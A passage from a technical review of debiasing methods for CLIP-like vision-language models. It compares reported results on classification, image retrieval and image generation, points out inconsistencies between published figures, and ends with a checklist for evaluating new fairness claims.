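
*Text-Only Training* also proposes a method that replaces training pictures with text. GPT-4o writes 1,000 short descriptions each of waterbirds, landbirds, land scenes and water scenes. A program joins random bird and scene descriptions to make 10,000 combined descriptions, with equal numbers for all four groups. The method then trains new word vectors in the class prompts, much as Berg and colleagues do, but uses the text encoder in place of the image encoder.

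Matching "waterbird" in a description to "waterbird" in a prompt is too easy, and the trained prompts then work poorly on pictures. The method therefore has to predict the bird and the background together. For a description with the correct combination $c$, the loss is

$$\sum_{k\neq c}\max(0,\ \gamma-P_c+P_k)$$

where $P_k$ is the probability of combination $k$ and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the correct one should win. For ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, predicting both raised worst-group accuracy from 71.5% to 87.8%. (The paper lists exactly the same 71.5%, and the same average, for ResNet-50, so one of the two starting points is probably a copying error.)

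### What the labels buy

The table compares worst-group accuracies. Calibrated projection, from Chuang and colleagues, is the baseline without any training.

| Method | Training data | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated projection | None | 74.0% | 68.8% | 82.2% | 76.1% |
| Ordinary linear classifier | Images, class labels | 7.9% | 65.9% | 11.9% | 28.3% |
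| FairerCLIP | Images, labels optional | 75.4% | 86.0% | 81.5% | 85.2% |
| Contrastive adapter | Images, class labels | 83.7% | 86.9% | 90.0% | 84.6% |
| Project-Probe-Aggregate | Images, class labels | 84.3% | 87.2% | 91.1% | 90.4% |
| Text-only training | Generated text | 84.0% | 87.8% | 86.4% | 85.3% |

On Waterbirds, training methods that take the rare groups into account score 10 to 19 points higher than calibrated projection, except for FairerCLIP with ResNet-50. But training on generated text works as well there as training on labelled pictures. Labelled pictures have a clear advantage only on CelebA, where Project-Probe-Aggregate scores about five points higher than text-only training.

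The last three methods also use more labels than the table shows. All three use worst-group accuracy on validation pictures to choose settings or decide when to stop training, and measuring that accuracy requires group labels. The Waterbirds validation split has 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training split.

Two tests suggest what happens without this help. *Text-Only Training* repeated the CelebA test with ResNet-50 as if nobody knew that gender was the problem, balancing the text for some other attribute and choosing settings by average accuracy. Worst-group accuracy was between 80.7% and 85.0%, depending on the attribute, compared with 86.4% in the original test. Zhu and colleagues had no validation pictures for BAR, a dataset of actions such as climbing and fishing in unusual places, so they used the classifier from the end of training. Its worst-group accuracy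 was 10 points higher than the zero-shot classifier's with ViT-L/14, but only 2 points higher with ResNet-50.

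## Do the corrections carry over to image search and image generation?

A search engine built on CLIP embeds the user's query and ranks pictures by their cosine similarity to it. Some image generators, including Stable Diffusion, take CLIP's text embedding of the prompt as input. Both use the same prompt embeddings as a zero-shot classifier, so the same kind of matrix can correct those embeddings.

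The corrections are harder to apply to image search and generation because users sometimes ask for a gender. "A photo of a doctor" should give both men and women, but "a photo of a female doctor" should give only women. A hair-colour classifier avoids this problem because its class prompts name no gender. Suppose the first coordinate of a prompt's embedding stands for medicine and the second for gender, with "doctor" at (0.98, 0.2), "male doctor" at (0.8, 0.6) and "female doctor" at (0.8, −0.6). Deleting the second coordinate and rescaling turns all three into (1, 0), so the three searches return the same pictures. Calibration with paired prompts has the same side effect because it is meant to make the two gendered prompts alike.

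### Search results after projection

Chuang and colleagues searched the FairFace validation pictures with ten neutral queries, such as "a photo of a smart person". The table shows the average MaxSkew of the top 1,000 results before and after calibrated projection.

| Attribute | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.206 → 0.102 | 0.206 → 0.200 |
| Race | 0.743 → 0.638 | 0.768 → 0.461 |
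| Age | 0.797 → 0.641 | 0.703 → 0.662 |

Skew fell in all six cases, but by very different amounts. With ViT-B/32, the share of the more common gender fell from roughly 61% to 55%, while with ViT-L/14 it hardly changed. For race, skew fell more with ViT-L/14, the larger model.

These queries all used adjectives. In *SANER*, Hirota, Chen and colleagues (2024) also tested occupations and activities, using plain projection with ViT-B/16. They measured gender skew on three photo collections and age and race skew on two each, giving seven comparisons per query type. Projection reduced skew in all seven comparisons for adjectives but increased it in five of seven for occupations. On FairFace, for example, race skew for occupations rose from 0.574 to 0.753. One possible reason is overcorrection, as in the bird example. MaxSkew depends on the most over-represented group, whichever it is, so replacing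 one dominant group with another doesn't lower it.

*Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also reports problems with age. Projection with bias prompts raised age skew for ViT-B/16 from 0.421 to 0.578 on UTKFace and from 0.657 to 0.777 on FairFace, but lowered it from 0.744 to 0.635 on FACET. ViT-B/32 showed the same pattern. The FairFace result contradicts the improvement for age that Chuang and colleagues found on that dataset. The uncorrected values also differ between the two papers, so the papers probably used different queries or age groups.

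Lian and colleagues used captioned photographs because a collection of faces can't be used to check whether the search still finds the right picture. They measured how often a caption's photograph appears in the top five results. Their MaxSkew compares each group's share of the results with its share of the collection. The groups are men and women on Flickr30K, and combinations of gender and skin tone on COCO.

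| Correction (ViT-L/14) | Flickr30K, skew | Flickr30K, found in top 5 | COCO, skew | COCO, found in top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.203 | 91.0% | 0.134 | 83.8% |
| Plain projection | 0.141 | 84.4% | 0.136 | 74.5% |
| Calibrated projection | 0.143 | 85.3% | 0.138 | 75.2% |
| CLIP-clip | 0.117 | 87.7% | 0.099 | 76.1% |
| Partial correction (Lian) | 0.118 | 90.4% | 0.101 | 81.1% |

CLIP-clip, an older method, drops the coordinates that carry the most information about gender. On COCO, both projections made search clearly worse and did not reduce skew. Part of the loss probably comes from captions such as "a woman in a red coat", where the projection removes the gender the user specified. Lian and colleagues' own method keeps some of the gender component in both texts and images, and search on Flickr30K stayed nearly as accurate as before.

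### Deciding when to correct

One way to limit the damage is to correct only some queries. Han and colleagues use a gate that first finds the picture $y^*$ that best matches the query $q$. It then compares the query's similarity to this picture with the average similarity of a list $A$ of demographic prompts, and switches the correction on if

$$S(q,y^*)-\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}S(a,y^*)<0.02$$

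Suppose the query "a photo of a nurse" has a similarity of 0.27 to its best match, and the demographic prompts have an average similarity of 0.26 to that same match. The difference is only 0.01, so the gate switches on. For "a photo of a truck", the demographic prompts are much less similar to the best match than the query is, so the gate stays off.

The method corrects each query with a short round of reinforcement learning. A larger CLIP model scores how well each of the top 1,024 pictures fits the query. If the gate is on, the reward also includes a penalty for pictures from over-represented groups. If 70% of the candidates are men, the reward for a man's picture falls by 0.2 times a fixed weight, and the reward for a woman's picture rises by the same amount. The method updates the text encoder ten times, runs one search, and then restores the original encoder. It needs labelled faces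 in advance to locate the groups in embedding space.

The gate's benefit is clear from a test of ViT-B/16 with age as the attribute:

| Version | Age skew, UTKFace | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.421 | 68.3% |
| Reward for fit only | 0.604 | 70.4% |
| Balancing for every query | 0.149 | 54.0% |
| Balancing only when the gate is on | 0.151 | 70.4% |

Balancing every query lowers accuracy by 16 points compared with gating and barely reduces skew any further. The gain over the original CLIP comes mostly from using a larger model as the judge. In a similar test for gender, a judge of the same size raised accuracy by only 0.4 points. On FACET, gender skew fell from 0.478 to 0.053 but age skew stayed at 0.74, perhaps because age is hard to see in photographs taken from a distance. A corrected query takes 467 milliseconds, compared with 4.5 for the original model.

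The gate switched on for at least 99.8% of queries on the two collections of people and 0.1% of queries on ImageNet. This test only separates people from objects. "A photo of a female doctor" is also about a person, and the demographic prompts should fit its best match well. The gate would therefore probably switch on, and the reward would then favour pictures of men.

*BioPro* addresses this case for captioning, with a gate that corrects an image's representation only if its component along the gender direction is small, which suggests that the gender is unclear. With the captioning model LLaVA-1.5, the share of captions with gendered words fell from 36.2% to 23.0% for photographs in which annotators couldn't tell the gender. It also fell from 80.3% to 68.7% where the gender was clear, so the gate still corrects many images that don't need it.

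### Training a correction for neutral prompts

SANER, a method from Hirota and colleagues, learns to change prompts that don't mention gender but not those that do. It first uses word lists to rewrite about 170,000 captions of pictures with people, so no one has to label the pictures. For example, it turns "A woman is eating salad" into "A person is eating salad" and also produces a version for each gender.

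A small network $r$ then adjusts the embedding $z$ of the neutral caption to $h=z+r(z)$. The main loss is the standard deviation of the similarities between $h$ and the gendered versions. For two genders this is

$$\tfrac12\,\big|\cos(h,z_{\text{female}})-\cos(h,z_{\text{male}})\big|$$

which is zero when the neutral caption is equally close to both. A second loss keeps the embedding of the original caption, which often names a gender, near its starting point. A third preserves the match between captions and pictures. After training, the network processes every prompt, so the different treatment of neutral and explicit prompts is learned behaviour rather than a fixed rule.

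SANER lowered the skew in all 21 comparisons of gender, age and race skew described above. ImageNet accuracy went from 65.4% to 65.2% with all the losses, and dropped to 58.8% without the second and third. The variety of captions also matters, since training on half of them left a gender skew of 0.157 for adjectives on FairFace, compared with 0.089 when training on all of them.

*Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (An, Jang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DebiasLens, which instead looks for parts of the representation that stand for one social group. It trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an embedding as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the embedding from that list. Each number, or unit, ideally stands for one recognisable feature. Training needs no labels, but DebiasLens then uses group labels to find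 units that are active in at least 90% of one group's examples and in less than 90% of every other group's. It sets the strongest such unit for each group to zero, reconstructs the embedding, and mixes 60% of the result with 40% of the original.

The table compares gender skew on FairFace with ViT-B/16.

| Correction | Adjectives | Occupations | Activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.229 | 0.337 | 0.195 |
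| Plain projection | 0.154 | 0.374 | 0.150 |
| BendVLM | 0.108 | 0.102 | 0.098 |
| SANER | 0.089 | 0.145 | 0.077 |
| DebiasLens, text | 0.071 | 0.162 | 0.142 |
| DebiasLens, images | 0.142 | 0.215 | 0.200 |

When correcting the text, DebiasLens does best on adjective queries, but BendVLM and SANER do better on the others. The gender results in the image encoder don't fit the paper's explanation in terms of "social neurons". Switching off the gender units gave a skew of 0.139, compared with 0.141 for random units. Nearly all of the improvement for gender must therefore come from replacing part of the embedding with a reconstruction, which loses some information whichever units are off. Switching off the age or race units did have a specific effect. For age, it lowered skew to 0.832, compared with 0.958 for random units.

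The reconstruction also lowered accuracy on a test with ten easy object classes, from 99.5% to 59.1% when the reconstructed image embeddings were used alone, and to 97.5% with the 60% mix. DebiasLens switches off the same units for every query, so it has no mechanism for exempting queries that specify a gender, such as "a female doctor", and the paper doesn't test such queries.

### Balancing generated pictures

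An image generator has to handle any prompt, so Chuang and colleagues computed one matrix for all occupations. They had GPT-4 list 100 job titles, used 80 to form paired prompts for men and women, and kept 20 for testing. They used the calibration without the plain projection because they wanted to balance gender in the pictures rather than erase it.

They measured imbalance by how far the groups' shares $p_a$ are from equal:

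$$D=\sqrt{\sum_a\Big(p_a-\frac{1}{|A|}\Big)^2}$$

With two genders, the share of the more common one is $0.5+D/\sqrt2$. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the 20 test professions. A CLIP classifier labelled 100 pictures per profession, and human annotators labelled a separate set of 25 per profession.

| Attribute | Labelled by | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | CLIP | 0.412 | 0.354 |
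| Gender | People | 0.472 | 0.372 |
| Race | CLIP | 0.528 | 0.455 |
| Race | People | 0.723 | 0.589 |

According to the human labels, the more common gender in each profession fell from an average of 83% of the pictures to 76%. The correction therefore works for jobs that weren't used to compute it, but most of the imbalance remains. CLIP's labels are a weaker measure, since CLIP may share the generator's stereotypes. Chuang and colleagues also applied the method to the prompt "a photo of a waterbird", with pairs made from 100 animal names. The sample pictures then included birds on land, while the original ones all showed water.

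The matrix reduced the average distance between the male and female prompts for the test professions from 0.54 to 0.16, which leaves the generator little information to distinguish "a male doctor" from "a female doctor". Chuang and colleagues didn't measure whether the generator still followed such prompts.

Hirota and colleagues also used Stable Diffusion 2.1 and human labels to compare plain projection with SANER. With projection, only 58% of pictures for "female" prompts showed women and 79% for "male" prompts showed men, compared with 100% for both without correction. On neutral prompts, projection lowered the share of the more common gender only from 86% to 83%. SANER lowered it to 78%, and its pictures still matched the gender in every prompt that specified one.

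Lian and colleagues found the same kind of loss. The first column of results shows the average share of the more common gender across 34 occupations, calculated from their values for $D$. The CLIP score measures how well the pictures fit the explicit prompts.

| Correction | More common gender, neutral prompts | Right gender, explicit prompts | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 75.4% | 32.8 |
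| Plain projection | 78% | 53.4% | 19.7 |
| Calibrated projection | 79% | 56.6% | 20.7 |
| SFID | 79% | 67.2% | 22.6 |
| Partial correction (Lian) | 78% | 74.6% | 24.2 |

The accuracy on explicit prompts covers only the five prompts with the lowest CLIP scores, which are the hardest cases. This probably explains why even the uncorrected generator got only 75.4% here but 100% in the other test. All four corrections balance neutral prompts about equally well, so they differ mainly in what they damage. Lian and colleagues' method keeps the requested gender almost as often as the original model, but its CLIP score falls by more than a quarter, which suggests that the pictures match their prompts less well in other ways. SANER's CLIP score on ordinary captions fell only from 31.2 to 31.0.

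*BioPro* offers a reason why removing gender from a prompt doesn't balance the pictures. A captioning model can write "a person", but an image generator usually has to draw someone who looks like a man or a woman. If the prompt doesn't specify gender, the generator can default to whichever gender is more common for that job. *BioPro*'s calibration term therefore pushes the embedding towards the rarer gender.

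Without correction, the more common gender made up 93.2% and 98.5% of the pictures for ten stereotyped occupations on two versions of the newer generator FLUX.1. Chuang and colleagues' method had little effect (92.3% and 98.7%), as did *BioPro*'s projection without the push (92.1% and 97.1%). With the push, the shares fell to 67.8% and 60.4%, and at most 0.2% of the pictures for prompts that specified a gender showed the wrong one. *DebFilter* (2026) reports that on SDXL, another generator, most existing corrections help moderately or worsen the imbalance, while its own method reaches 62.1%.

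*BioPro* can also make generated skies and forests darker. However, the paper reports only average brightness, which doesn't show whether the pictures became more varied or just darker overall.

### Are equal shares the right target?

Most of these tests treat equal shares for each group as ideal. *Mitigating Test-Time Bias for Fair Image Retrieval* (2023) explicitly chooses this target and names proportional representation as the alternative. *Multi-Group Proportional Representation in Retrieval* (2024) uses proportional representation. Lian and colleagues use both targets. They compare the shares in search results with those in the collection, and the shares in generated images with an equal split.

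The same search results can count as biased or unbiased depending on the target shares they are compared with. If a collection is 70% men and a search returns 70% men, MaxSkew is 0.34 against equal shares and 0 against the collection's shares. Equal shares can also conflict with relevance. Suppose a collection has 100 photographs of surgeons, 20 of them women, and the user looks at the top 50 results. Half of these can be women only if at least five results don't show surgeons. The case for equal shares is stronger for image generators, which can produce as many images of female surgeons as needed.

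Proportional shares avoid this conflict but keep whatever imbalance the collection has. If photographers or editors rarely picked women to illustrate articles about surgery, a proportional search will also return few women. Using the real share of women among surgeons would avoid that, but someone would have to choose a country and a year and find reliable figures. The present-day share would be wrong for a historical picture. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform target may not suit every task.

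A search engine could also aim to rank pictures of actual surgeons equally well whatever their gender, without fixing the share of each gender in the results. This resembles the equal-opportunity measure for classifiers. It would stop a woman's photograph from ranking lower because of her gender, though the results could still be mostly men. It also requires knowing who in the collection is a surgeon, which is possible for occupations but not for many of the adjectives in these tests. For a query like "a photo of an evil person", returning no faces at all is better than returning faces from each group equally.

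## How far can the reported gains be trusted?

The same correction can score very differently across papers. On Waterbirds with ResNet-50, Chuang and colleagues report 74.0% worst-group accuracy for calibrated projection, while Lu and colleagues, who ran it as a baseline for their own method, got 64.8%. Scores differ even before any correction, with plain CLIP ViT-L/14 at 45.3% in the first paper and 31.9% in the second.

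### Old methods, new numbers

The table compares earlier worst-group accuracies (before the arrow) with those of Lu and colleagues (after it). The earlier figures in the first row are from Chuang and colleagues.

| Method | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 39.6 → 35.4 | 45.3 → 31.9 | 75.9 → 69.7 | 72.8 → 73.4 |
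| Calibrated projection | 74.0 → 64.8 | 68.8 → 58.6 | 82.2 → 69.1 | 76.1 → 77.7 |
| Ideal words | – → 39.1 | 64.6 → 64.2 | – → 65.7 | 83.9 → 76.7 |
| PerceptionCLIP | 35.7 → 48.2 | 61.1 → 54.1 | – → 80.2 | 80.8 → 78.7 |
| RoboShot | – → 26.6 | 45.2 → 45.2 | – → 74.0 | 82.6 → 82.6 |

A lower final score doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gain, because the starting scores differ too. Calibrated projection's gains on Waterbirds hold up well: they were 34 and 24 points in the original tests, and 29 and 27 points in the later ones. On CelebA with ResNet-50, the original tests found a gain of 6.3 points, but the later ones found a loss of 0.6.

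Lu and colleagues also tried calibrated projection on models that Chuang and colleagues hadn't used for classification. With ViT-B/32, it gained 13.6 points on Waterbirds and lost 1.0 on CelebA. With ALIGN, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 47.5% to 28.4%.

The results that Hasanebrahimi and colleagues (2026) list for the same older methods are almost certainly not new measurements. They match those of Lu and colleagues to the second decimal, apart from four entries for Waterbirds, three of which are inconsistent with the other figures given for the same method. For example, for calibrated projection with ResNet-50, they list a worst-group accuracy of 60.84%, an average of 84.47% and a gap of 19.67 points. That average and gap imply a worst-group accuracy of 64.80%, which is what Lu and colleagues report, so 60.84% is probably a copying error.

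The error for RoboShot with ResNet-50 is much larger. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues report accuracies of 69.60% for the worst group and 96.05% on average, which differ by 26.45 points, but they give the gap as 42.45. Lu and colleagues report 26.61% and 69.06%, which do differ by 42.45 points. *SAGE* reports a worst-group accuracy of 27.6% for the same combination, so the lower worst-group figure is the credible one.

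This leaves only one set of later results for the older methods, and it comes from a paper that proposes a competing method. Developers of a new method have little reason to search for the best prompts for an old one.

### Where the differences come from

The plain classifier uses only class prompts, so the corrections can't explain the gap between 45.3% and 31.9%. Chuang and colleagues used the prompt "This is a picture of a waterbird." while Lu and colleagues used "a photo of a waterbird". The models may also differ, because Lu and colleagues took their weights from OpenCLIP, which offers several sets of weights for the same backbone.

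The corrections also depend on the choice of bias prompts. Chuang and colleagues used eight sentences for Waterbirds and six for CelebA. Lu and colleagues list two for Waterbirds and only the words "female" and "male" for CelebA. It's unclear which prompts their baselines used. Their main text says that each method used its original prompts where these existed, but their appendix says that all methods used the new ones. The appendix also lists no paired prompts, which calibration needs. Chuang and colleagues lost 17 points on Waterbirds and 29 on CelebA when they left the class names out of the pairs, so a different choice of pairs could explain most of the disagreement.

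Lu and colleagues tested how prompt wording affects accuracy, using ViT-B/32 on Waterbirds. The table shows worst-group accuracy in their main comparison and with two other templates for the bias prompts.

| Method | Main comparison | Only "water" or "land" | "A photo with a spurious feature, water" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated projection | 55.0% | 64.1% | 67.1% |
| PerceptionCLIP | 59.8% | 23.4% | 46.2% |
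| RoboShot | 54.4% | 44.4% | 46.0% |
| TIE* | 61.2% | 56.1% | 67.6% |
| TIE | 71.4% | 71.0% | 69.6% |

TIE* beats calibrated projection by 6 points in the main comparison but loses to it by 8 when the prompts are single words. A ranking based on one set of prompts can therefore reflect the prompts more than the methods. TIE does not show this dependence on the prompts, but it is also given the true background of every picture.

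The data split is another source of confusion. Lu and colleagues list 48.21% for PerceptionCLIP with ResNet-50 in a table next to results from the test split, but this figure apparently comes from the training split. The Waterbirds training split has 56 waterbirds on land, and 27 correct out of 56 gives 48.21%. The groups in the test split have 642 or 2,255 pictures, and no whole number of correct answers out of either gives that percentage.

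Average accuracy is even harder to compare, because the papers describe their measures without specifying how they weight the groups. For RoboShot with ViT-L/14, Adila and colleagues and Lu and colleagues both report 45.2% accuracy for the worst group, but the average is 79.9% in one paper and 64.4% in the other. The results for ViT-B/32 follow the same pattern. Most likely the predictions are the same and only the group weights differ. If so, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy for the same classifier is 35 or 19 points, depending on the weights.

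Finally, there is chance. If a group has $n$ pictures and the accuracy is $p$, the usual 95% margin is about

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The 95% margin of error is about 4 points for 642 waterbirds on land at an accuracy near 50%, and about 6 points for the 180 blond men in CelebA's test split at an accuracy of 80%. Two methods tested on the same pictures can be compared more precisely if we know which pictures they disagree on, but the published tables contain only accuracies.

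### When a fairness measure disagrees

Lian and colleagues tested both projection methods with a different measure. Let $p_g^k$ be the share of people in group $g$ and class $k$ whom the classifier recognises as class $k$. For each class, they take the largest difference between any two groups, and then average over the $K$ classes:

$$\Delta_{\text{avg}}=\frac1K\sum_{k}\max_{g,g'}\big|p_g^k-p_{g'}^k\big|$$

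On CelebA, the groups are young and old men and women. On FACET, they are men and women, and the classes are 18 occupations. The table gives this average gap, in points, and the F1 score. BLIP is another image-text model.

| Model | Correction | CelebA, F1 | CelebA, gap | FACET, F1 | FACET, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | None | 54.0 | 25.1 | 70.8 | 8.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Projection | 49.3 | 26.0 | 68.6 | 9.0 |
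| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Calibrated | 50.1 | 26.1 | 69.3 | 9.2 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | None | 60.7 | 15.3 | 59.2 | 9.3 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | Projection | 56.4 | 14.6 | 47.8 | 8.8 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | Calibrated | 55.6 | 14.5 | 49.6 | 8.9 |
| BLIP | None | 46.9 | 14.7 | 68.4 | 8.8 |
| BLIP | Projection | 48.2 | 14.6 | 58.3 | 8.5 |
| BLIP | Calibrated | 49.6 | 14.4 | 59.5 | 8.0 |

The two projections' harm to accuracy is clearer than any effect on fairness. With ViT-L/14, neither projection reduced the average gap on either dataset, and both lowered F1. With the other two models, the gap fell by less than a point, while F1 on FACET dropped by 9 to 11 points.

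PRISM-mini, which is also a plain projection, lowered the CelebA gap to 24.2 in this comparison, so the failure with ViT-L/14 doesn't mean that projection fails in general. A second measure, which covers only the hair colour with the larger differences, improved from 45.0 to about 42 on CelebA even with Chuang and colleagues' prompts.

The published values of the two measures also can't both follow the paper's printed formulas. The second measure averages the differences over all pairs of groups. With four groups, that average can be at most two-thirds of the largest difference, so a value of 45.0 requires a largest difference of at least 67.5 points for one hair colour. The first measure would then be at least 33.8, but the published value is 25.1. Comparisons between methods may still be valid if the same program computed all the values, but it's unclear what the values mean.

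A correction can raise worst-group accuracy and still fail a test like this, partly because the test compares different groups. A correction for gender shouldn't be expected to remove a difference between young and old people. But this can also happen when the groups are the same, as the following invented accuracies show.

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Blond men | 70% | 76% |
| Blond women | 80% | 92% |
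| Not blond, men | 90% | 86% |
| Not blond, women | 85% | 76% |

Worst-group accuracy rises from 70% to 76%, but the accuracy gap between men and women grows from 10 to 16 points among blond people and from 5 to 10 among non-blond people. The average gap therefore grows from 7.5 to 13 points. Lian and colleagues combine CelebA's validation and test splits. With the group sizes in that combined set, the F1 score for "blond" falls from 62 to 59, because about 14% of the people are blond and the classifier now labels many more non-blond people as blond.

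In this example, the correction mostly made the classifier more likely to answer "blond". Such a shift raises the accuracy of the worst-performing group without making the classifier depend less on gender. Lian and colleagues' comparison doesn't include worst-group accuracy, so it can't show whether the same thing happened with calibrated projection. The possibility is still a good reason to ask for every group's accuracy instead of only the lowest.

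### What each method is told

Some methods also get much more help than others. The table lists what each method needs besides the model and the class names.

| Method | Who names the bias | Pictures and labels |
|---|---|---|
| Group prompts, ideal words | The user, with all its values | None |
| Calibrated projection | The user, in bias prompts and paired prompts | None |
| PerceptionCLIP | The user, possibly helped by a language model | None for classification |
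| RoboShot, PRISM | A language model | None |
| Partial correction by Lian and colleagues | The user names the groups, a language model writes the prompts | None |
| *SAGE* | Nobody | None |
| TIE* | The user, with all its values | Unlabelled pictures from the task |
| TIE | The user, with all its values | Pictures from the task, and the true attribute of every test picture |
| DAT* | The user, with all its values | Reference pictures with class labels |
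| DAT | The user, with all its values | Reference pictures with class and attribute labels |

*Think Twice* (2025) also tries to reduce bias without being told what the bias is. It uses CLIP to locate the object, then classifies only that part of the picture. This still assumes that the source of bias lies outside the object, which is true when the source is a lake behind a woodpecker but not when it is a face in a test of hair colour.

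Lu and colleagues say a "zero-shot" method should use no training, no labels and no language model. Only TIE* comes close to meeting this strict standard, since TIE needs the true attribute of every picture.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues defend calling DAT zero-shot by pointing out that its reference set is small and fixed, and that one variant of RoboShot learns an extra projection from unlabelled pictures and a small labelled validation set. The point about RoboShot is fair, but DAT relies on 224 labelled examples for Waterbirds, and most people would call that few-shot classification. The proper baseline would be a simple classifier trained on the same 224 pictures, which the paper's main tables don't include.

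The term "zero-shot" best fits methods that need only text. Even these methods often need labelled pictures for choosing settings, such as the weight $\lambda$ in calibrated projection. DAT has more settings to choose. It uses 56 reference pictures per group on Waterbirds, 128 on CelebA, 40 on the COVID-19 X-rays and 50 on the satellite photographs, with 10 or 30 neighbours and a correction strength of 1 or 10. A user with a new dataset would have to guess these values or label enough pictures to test them.

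### Beyond the two benchmarks

Most of the evidence for classification comes from Waterbirds and CelebA. Lu and colleagues and Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also tested skin photographs, chest X-rays and satellite photographs. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Method | Skin | COVID-19 X-rays | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 42.2% | 44.8% | 18.1% |
| Group prompts | 12.1% | 27.6% | 8.8% |
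| Ideal words | 41.4% | 23.5% | 11.1% |
| Calibrated projection | 21.4% | 44.8% | 19.5% |
| PerceptionCLIP | 41.6% | 48.8% | 12.6% |
| RoboShot | 53.3% | 32.8% | 10.9% |
| TIE* | 61.1% | 50.2% | 19.8% |
| TIE | 65.9% | 52.2% | 20.2% |
| DAT* | – | 72.4% | 18.6% |
| DAT | – | 65.2% | 27.8% |

The four methods that change only the text (group prompts, ideal words, calibrated projection and PerceptionCLIP) have twelve results between them here, of which two are better than with no correction, one is the same and nine are worse. Calibrated projection halved worst-group accuracy on the skin photographs with coloured patches.

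The prompts may partly explain the poor results. Lu and colleagues describe the two cases as "There exists no color patch" and "There exists a color patch", and the text encoder may barely distinguish these sentences. The older methods also had no published prompts for most of these tests, so Lu and colleagues generated some with ChatGPT. The methods' developers might have written better ones, but a new user would also have no published prompts to work from.

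The X-ray results are too noisy to rank the methods. The percentages match groups of roughly 23 to 58 images; 44.8%, for example, is 13 out of 29, which has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. DAT* beat DAT by 7 points despite using less information, which also looks like chance. On the satellite images, the uncorrected classifier is right only 26% of the time on average, probably mainly because it can't recognise many of the 62 classes. Removing the influence of the region won't fix that.

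The corrections were also tested on old encoders. CLIP and ALIGN date from 2021, BLIP from 2022 and BiomedCLIP from 2023. Lu and colleagues used BiomedCLIP for the medical pictures because ordinary CLIP had a worst-group accuracy of 0% on them. Newer encoders such as SigLIP 2 appear in audits of uncorrected classifiers, but those audits don't show whether the corrections would help. Correction may matter less than expected for some tasks. In the audit by Sarridis and colleagues, encoders trained on the filtered DFN-5B collection averaged 86.2% accuracy in CelebA's worst group without any correction. The best result for calibrated projection on that dataset is 82.2%, although the prompts differ.

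The tests of social bias are narrower than their names suggest. They use binary gender as annotators perceived it. Lian and colleagues left out people in FACET whose gender was labelled non-binary or unsure, and dropped 34 of the 52 occupations because they had fewer than 1,000 pictures. Dropping those occupations makes the estimates more stable but excludes rare occupations, where a classifier may well perform worst.

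Few tests cover combinations of attributes, which take more pictures to check. A classifier can treat men and women equally on average, and old and young people too, but still fail older women. Lian and colleagues list eleven earlier methods and mark none as tested on combinations.

### Checking a new claim

These questions would have caught most of the problems above:

1. What does the uncorrected classifier score with the same model, class prompts and pictures? Figures from another paper don't count as a baseline.
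2. Do the numbers add up? The average minus the gap should equal the worst-group accuracy, and each percentage should match a whole number of pictures in the stated split.
3. What is the accuracy of every group before and after, and how many pictures are in the smallest one?
4. How does the paper weight the groups in its average?
5. Could a general shift towards one class explain the gain? Subtracting the average image embedding is a cheap way to find out.
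6. Do the results survive a few reasonable rewordings of the prompts, for the older methods as well as the new one?
7. Does the method get labels or pictures that its competitors don't? If so, how well does a simple classifier do with the same information?
8. Who chose the settings, and had they already seen results on the test data?
9. Does the method help on a dataset and an encoder that played no part in its design?
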